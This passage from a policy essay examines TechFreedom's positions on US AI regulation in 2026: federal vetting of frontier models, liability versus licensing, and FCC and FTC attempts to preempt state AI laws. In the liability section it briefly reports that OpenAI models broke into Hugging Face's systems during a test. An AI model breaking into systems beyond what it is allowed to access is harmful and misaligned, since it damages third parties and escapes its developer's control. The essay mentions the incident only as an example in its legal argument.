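There is now decent evidence for the first. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. This informal review delayed the launch by twelve days, and a formal licence with appeals and paperwork could easily take longer. The SB 1047 veto letter cited Europe as its evidence that regulation holds technology back. That evidence is weaker, since Europe also has less venture capital and a more divided market.

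A delay in release is not enough to support the second claim. If American developers lead by six months and the government holds every new model for 30 days while research continues, their lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. A rule that made research 10% slower would be far worse, because developers would lose six months of progress over five years. So the China argument applies mainly to rules that slow development, which do much more damage than a short review before release.

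After the summer's delays, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, still described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as having "a clear lead". A few weeks' interruption evidently did not put China ahead, but that is little evidence of what years of licensing would do. Opponents of regulation have seldom offered evidence of their own on that question. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* objected that OpenAI, in its letter against the California bill, predicted lost competitiveness without naming one provision that would cause it.

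### When a lawsuit comes too late

The most serious objection to TechFreedom's position comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares lawsuits after an accident with safety rules before it. The threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful because they expect to pay for the damage they cause. Shavell showed that the threat works badly if the damage exceeds what a company can pay, if victims are unlikely to sue, or if the regulator knows more about the risk than the company does.

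Severe AI harm fits the first condition best. If an AI developer worth $10 billion has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it has. It would therefore refuse to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, although society would gain $700 million. These figures are invented, but a company's expected loss falls short of the expected damage whenever the possible damage exceeds its assets, because a court can't make it pay money it doesn't have. Compensation also fails when the harm is mass death, even if the company is rich.

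Lawsuits are also unlikely when victims cannot tell who harmed them. Some incidents in 2026 suggest how that could happen, though none approached the scale of harm that SB 1047 targeted. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI disclosed it. Two other incidents came to light later. One, in May, involved RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the other was a June breach of an Australian government health portal. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to European regulators and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. Unclear reporting rules may partly explain this.

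They also expose a problem with the veto letter's remedy, which was to hold "bad actors directly responsible". In the Hugging Face case there was no outside bad actor to pursue, because the model was acting during its own developer's test.

Shavell's remaining condition gives free-market writers their best reply. A developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, but a licence leaves the judgment to the official. In *AI Regulation*, Ho warns more generally that lawyers may propose regulation that is technically impossible. A free-market critic can add that it is unfair to compare real courts with an imaginary regulator who is informed, quick and honest, because real agencies may be captured or politically vindictive, and they lose nothing when they block a useful product. On some questions, however, the government knows more than developers do. Intelligence agencies, for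 example, may know which power grids are exposed and who is trying to attack them.

Shavell's conditions therefore strongly support imposing some duty before harm occurs, at least on the few developers whose models could cause damage they cannot pay for. But they don't show that the duty should be a licence, which would let an official decide which models the public may use. Compulsory insurance would address the inability to pay, and a duty to report incidents would help victims find out whom to sue, without giving officials that power.

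### Vetting without a licence

Since June 2026 the federal government has come close to making that decision anyway. The process began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. In May the White House invited technology executives to watch President Trump sign an order on reviewing such models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026). Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June.

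The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence.

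Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down. Londoño (2026) writes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that Fable returned weeks later with tighter restrictions, after private negotiations. OpenAI's delayed launch of GPT-5.6 came between the controls and Fable's return.

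Critics who otherwise have little in common call this programme licensing. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress considers it "voluntary" in name only. Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "a licensing system in disguise" and in some ways worse than actual licensing, because a drug regulator at least has to follow a known procedure and give technical reasons. *What Should Be Done*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, was milder in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, but warned that a voluntary review with classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later".

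The description seems fair for June and July. Officials decided when the public could use two companies' models, and Anthropic's experience showed what the government could do to a developer it distrusted. The security concern may still have been genuine, and Conner allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but there was no public standard for judging it.

The system's performance since then is harder to judge. The administration finished its framework in August and showed it to large technology companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that it planned to exempt open models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. The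 exemption reduces these developers' disadvantage for now, but they cannot plan for its end without seeing the rules. The capture argument therefore still applies even with a high threshold. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

TechFreedom does not appear to have taken a prominent position on the order. Its principles suggest it would oppose the order, since the review comes before any harm and Congress never passed a law establishing it, although the exemption for open models is close to what TechFreedom had asked for. Londoño proposes a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what officials may do. The next Congress may be willing to write one. In November, Londoño (2026) noted in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible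 Approach* that many of its members want heavier regulation than he does, and that Trump might veto any bill.

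## Why does it resist federal agencies that want to override state AI laws?

TechFreedom thinks only Congress can override state AI laws. It agrees with the Trump administration that the country needs a single national AI policy. But when the administration tried to get one through the FCC and the FTC, TechFreedom objected that Congress had given neither agency the power to impose it. It also objected to the FTC's plan for policing AI accuracy, which it believes would make the agency a judge of political bias.

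### One state's rule for the whole country

AI companies usually sell the same service nationwide, so a rule in one state can affect users everywhere. Jung made this argument to a House working group on privacy in April 2025. He warned that the hundreds of AI bills states were then considering would impose conflicting duties on the same companies, while Europe and China had each settled on a single approach. He also thought that states lacked the capacity to regulate such a fast-moving technology, and that uniform rules would make it cheaper for small firms to enter the market.

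In September 2025, Szóka, Sayyed and Jung extended the complaint to general consumer protection law in comments to the Justice Department. Every state has its own version of the FTC Act, but only thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to follow federal interpretations. All of these state laws let private citizens sue, which the FTC Act doesn't, and most offer extra remedies such as triple damages. Section 230 let earlier internet companies ignore many of these differences, but TechFreedom argues that it doesn't protect a company whose AI helps write the content.

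It proposed that Congress bar states from applying their own laws to AI services, or at least to large ones, and instead let state attorneys general enforce Section 5 in federal court. An attorney general would give the FTC 30 days' notice, and the FTC could join the case or take it over. States could not seek fines over novel practices, though Congress might let courts order refunds. Judges would give "substantial weight" to the FTC's reading of the law.

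This plan would keep the states as enforcers but remove some of the general law that TechFreedom relies on when it says AI is already regulated. The deference to the FTC is even odder, since TechFreedom has complained for years about the agency's untested doctrines. If Congress had adopted the plan in 2025, judges in AI cases might now have to give some weight to the FTC's theory of AI accuracy, which Szóka considers unconstitutional.

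### The case for state laws

A footnote in TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter to the FTC, contains a good argument for state laws. It quotes a federal court in Texas, which observed that the FTC itself had encouraged state laws against deception because there was more of it than the federal government could police. State enforcement seems especially useful when the FTC has only two members and can reverse itself within about a year, as it did over Rytr.

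A group that believes in trial and error might be expected to welcome fifty states trying different rules, but Jung answers that one state's experiment affects everyone else. This is persuasive for rules about training models, since a developer can't easily train a separate model for each state. It is less persuasive for rules about hiring or lending, where a company can more easily change its practices in one state.

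A state can also revise its own experiment, as Colorado did. Its AI Act, which prohibited "algorithmic discrimination", had not taken effect by February 2026, and the state replaced it that May. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the rules at the centre of the federal campaign. Critics of the patchwork of state laws can fairly reply that companies may already have spent money preparing for the repealed rules.

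In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws but didn't enact it. Many opponents objected that it would also block ordinary consumer protection. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the FTC to explain when federal law displaces state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". The order could not itself give the FTC new powers over the states. Given its members' support for regulation, the Congress elected in November 2026 seems unlikely to pass a statute that removes state rules without putting federal duties in their place.

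### AI, Netflix and the FCC

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the FCC to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its work. FCC Chairman Carr suggested that the agency might already have the power to override them. Dunstan, Szóka and Jung argued against this view that October.

The Supreme Court held in 1986 that an agency can preempt state law only within its own powers, and Congress created the FCC to regulate communication by wire and radio. The most widely used federal definition of AI covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and doesn't mention networks. Many AI systems send their results over a network, but that doesn't let the FCC regulate AI, just as moving produce by highway doesn't let the Department of Transportation regulate farming.

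AI is not a telecommunications service either. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as transmitting information of the user's choosing, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An AI system can run entirely inside a data centre and transmit nothing outside it. Even an online chatbot doesn't seem to meet the definition, because people use it to get back something different from what they sent.

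The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary authority", a power to regulate matters outside the areas Congress expressly gave it, to carry out a duty Congress assigned it. Courts require the FCC to point to such a duty. In 2005 a federal appeals court rejected FCC rules protecting copyright in broadcasts because they appeared to be "ancillary to nothing". Five years later the same court held that a general statement of congressional policy was not enough to support this authority.

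TechFreedom uses Netflix to argue that sending a lot of data over the network doesn't bring AI under the FCC's authority either. Netflix accounts for as much as 15% of the world's internet traffic, according to a figure TechFreedom cites, yet the FCC has never regulated it. The agency calls companies that send content over the network but don't run it "edge providers", and it declined to regulate them even in 2015, when it imposed its strictest rules on broadband companies.

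Carr's suggestion relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which bars state and local rules that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service. The section is of little use against state AI laws if AI isn't a telecommunications service. Courts have also required that a rule create a substantial obstacle to providing service, not just raise its cost, and they have let states keep policing matters such as deceptive phone bills.

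The argument seems right for ordinary AI services. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, also concluded that the FCC could not preempt state AI laws, although it tied that conclusion to the legal status of broadband. The FCC might have a better claim if a state law affected the network directly, for example by stopping phone companies from using AI to route calls.

### Why a policy statement cannot preempt

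The FTC has authority over most companies that sell AI, but that does not give it authority over the states. *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited* (Jung, 2026) reviews the ways federal law can displace state law. Congress can expressly preempt state law, but it did not do so in the FTC Act. Federal law can also occupy an entire field, as it does in nuclear safety, but it does not occupy consumer protection, where every state has its own laws and the FTC often helps enforce them.

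That leaves a conflict, in which a company cannot obey both state and federal law. A state law that forced companies to deceive their customers would create one, but Jung wrote that no such law was in effect. He pointed out that Google's own training decisions led Gemini to draw America's founding fathers as black, the best-known complaint about "woke AI". Courts also presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law unless it made that clear.

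Jung concluded that the FTC would have to issue a formal rule identifying the conflict. Doing so requires two rounds of public notice and evidence that the deception is widespread, and would probably involve hearings, so it could easily take several years.

The executive order gave the FTC until 11 March 2026 to issue a much quicker policy statement. The day before the deadline, TechFreedom asked the agency to take public comments first. Its letter repeated the complaint that the FTC's AI cases had produced no settled law to summarise. It also quoted Ferguson, who had objected in a 2024 dissent to agencies announcing "de facto rules" through supposedly non-binding statements. In the accompanying press release, Jung added that outside views mattered more now that both remaining commissioners belonged to the same party.

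The FTC missed the deadline, so accounts that date its statement to March are wrong. It released a draft on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month, which BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) called a "curious step" for such a weak form of guidance. TechFreedom commended the FTC for seeking comments but argued that the draft was unconstitutional.

### The FTC's theory of accuracy

TechFreedom had wanted a policy statement that explained past cases. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) instead offers a new theory of deception. It claims that AI companies have told consumers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer the technology allows, so consumers expect a sincere attempt at accuracy. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers its system towards a different goal is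 likely to deceive them. The FTC's example is a developer who trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) describes two limits on the theory. Ordinary "hallucinations", false answers caused by the technology's limitations, would not break the law, though misleading users about how often they occur might. A company could also avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but the notice would have to be prominent and lasting enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service might not qualify.

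The FTC then applies the theory to state law. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that a company that alters its outputs to comply with a state law could still be deceiving its users. The FTC (2026) said when it announced the draft that Colorado's AI Act appeared to coerce companies into advancing "the state's ideological objectives", and that federal law implicitly preempts such a law to the extent the two conflict. It also considers Colorado's revised law suspect, because an AI company might be liable when its customers use the product in a discriminatory way.

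The option to disclose weakens this preemption theory. If a company can prevent deception by telling users that it adjusts answers to meet Colorado's law, it can obey both laws, and the conflict Jung described doesn't arise. Arnold & Porter identify a possible fallback for the FTC, which could argue that Colorado's law obstructs a federal purpose by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. Courts sometimes displace state laws on that ground even when a company can obey both laws. ICLE wants a uniform national policy but doubts this argument would work, because state AI laws don't necessarily frustrate the purposes of the FTC Act.

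The draft also treats efforts to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says this contradicts more than a decade of research. Suppose an employer used to hire 30% of qualified men who applied but only 15% of equally qualified women. A model trained on those records could predict the employer's past decisions well and still be wrong about who is qualified. Correcting it would make it better at identifying qualified applicants, which is its real purpose. Jung expected Colorado to defend its law with a similar argument. Other corrections may well reduce accuracy, but the FTC would need evidence about a particular system to know.

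### Encyclopaedias, Fox News and chatbots

Szóka, Jung and Santana Boulton, a TechFreedom legal fellow, filed the group's main objection on 31 July. It depends on the difference between commercial speech, which proposes a transaction, and other speech, which the First Amendment protects more strongly. An advertisement for a chatbot may be commercial speech, but the chatbot's answer to a question about history generally isn't, and TechFreedom regards that answer as the developer's own speech. The three accept that the FTC could act if a chatbot recommended a product because of a hidden payment.

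TechFreedom argues that the FTC cannot test an AI company's promise of neutrality without judging its model's answers. In 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised "scholarly impartiality" and no bias of any kind, which is more than most AI companies promise. The FTC later brought cases against encyclopaedia publishers over their sales practices, but never over the balance of their articles. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn asked the agency to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the FTC's Republican chairman at the time, declined because he saw no way to assess the complaint "without evaluating the content of the news at issue".

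TechFreedom's main precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Texas defended a law meant to correct what it saw as bias against conservatives on social media. The Supreme Court said that it is not the government's job to "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". That case concerned feeds made up of other people's posts, so applying it to text written by a machine would extend the ruling. ICLE argues that the extension is small because developers make editorial judgments when they choose training material and set rules for outputs. In "AI + 1A", a paper TechFreedom published in March 2026, Barthold made the related argument that even if a language model is a product, its "entire function is to emit speech" that people have a right to receive.

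An opponent of the FTC's politics could reach the same conclusion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) quotes Barthold's paper and adds that, after a model's initial training, developers have to teach it how to answer questions, which involves choosing which answers are better. There is therefore no neutral version that the FTC could tell a company to restore. The three groups also note that the draft singles out "equity" and "historical injustices", which suggests that the FTC objects to one side of a political argument.

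TechFreedom thinks the companies' slogans are too vague to enforce anyway. The draft cites OpenAI's statement that it is working to make AI "more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking". Courts treat such statements as puffery, not factual promises. The FTC's evidence of what consumers expect is also weak. It relies on a report that only 8.7% of users check important facts in their conversations with Anthropic's Claude, but TechFreedom says the others may just be busy or lazy.

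ICLE adds that the companies' terms warn users about mistakes. That addresses only part of the FTC's theory, because a warning about accidental errors doesn't disclose that a company is steering the answers on purpose.

The FTC presents disclosure as a way for developers to comply, but TechFreedom calls it compelled speech. The Supreme Court lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial" notices about products. A notice that a chatbot is not designed to give the best possible answer would be neither, since the chatbot's developer presumably believes that its own choices improve the answers.

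In *Public Comment re*, a filing for the Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) agree with the FTC that laws like Colorado's threaten free speech, but they don't want one federal regulator to replace many state ones. They point to Anthropic's Fable 5, which returned after the government's intervention with filters that send some questions to weaker models. Under the FTC's theory, that safety measure could look deceptive because it steers users away from the answer they asked for. Clear disclosure might protect Anthropic, but the company would have to guess how much disclosure was enough.

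### Where Szóka and Sayyed differ

Szóka's argument is strongest against the draft's vague promises and disputed political questions, and weaker where a company makes a specific claim about its own conduct. If a developer advertised that it gave its chatbot no political instructions but secretly instructed it to favour one party, the FTC could show that the advertisement was false by reading the instructions, without evaluating the chatbot's answers. In response to general worries about bias, TechFreedom says that users can compare chatbots and switch. Comparison may reveal an obvious slant, but a subtle one is much harder to notice.

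Sayyed, who once ran the FTC's policy planning office, filed separate comments that are more open to such a case. In a TechFreedom press release, he said that consumers "deserve to know" when a company has designed an AI system to pursue objectives other than the ones it told them about. He called this a "sound goal" that the FTC was pursuing by "unsound means". In its draft, he argues, the FTC presumes promises that no company made and expectations that no evidence supports. It also presumes that the supposed deception matters to consumers' choices, and it demands disclosure for some viewpoints but not others. He believes the FTC could fix these problems by applying its 1983 test for deception.

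Szóka and Sayyed agree that the FTC should not adopt the draft as written, and Szóka's comments also rely on the 1983 test. But Szóka thinks the First Amendment bars the agency from policing bias in an AI's answers at all, while Sayyed's objections are mostly about proof. Sayyed would probably let the FTC pursue the developer with the hidden instructions if it could show what the company promised and that the promise mattered to customers. Sayyed's position seems better, provided the FTC checks only what the company did and does not judge the chatbot's opinions.

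The statement was still a proposal at the end of August 2026. Sayyed's comments would let the FTC keep a narrower version, while Szóka's would limit it to little more than ordinary false advertising and hidden sponsorship.
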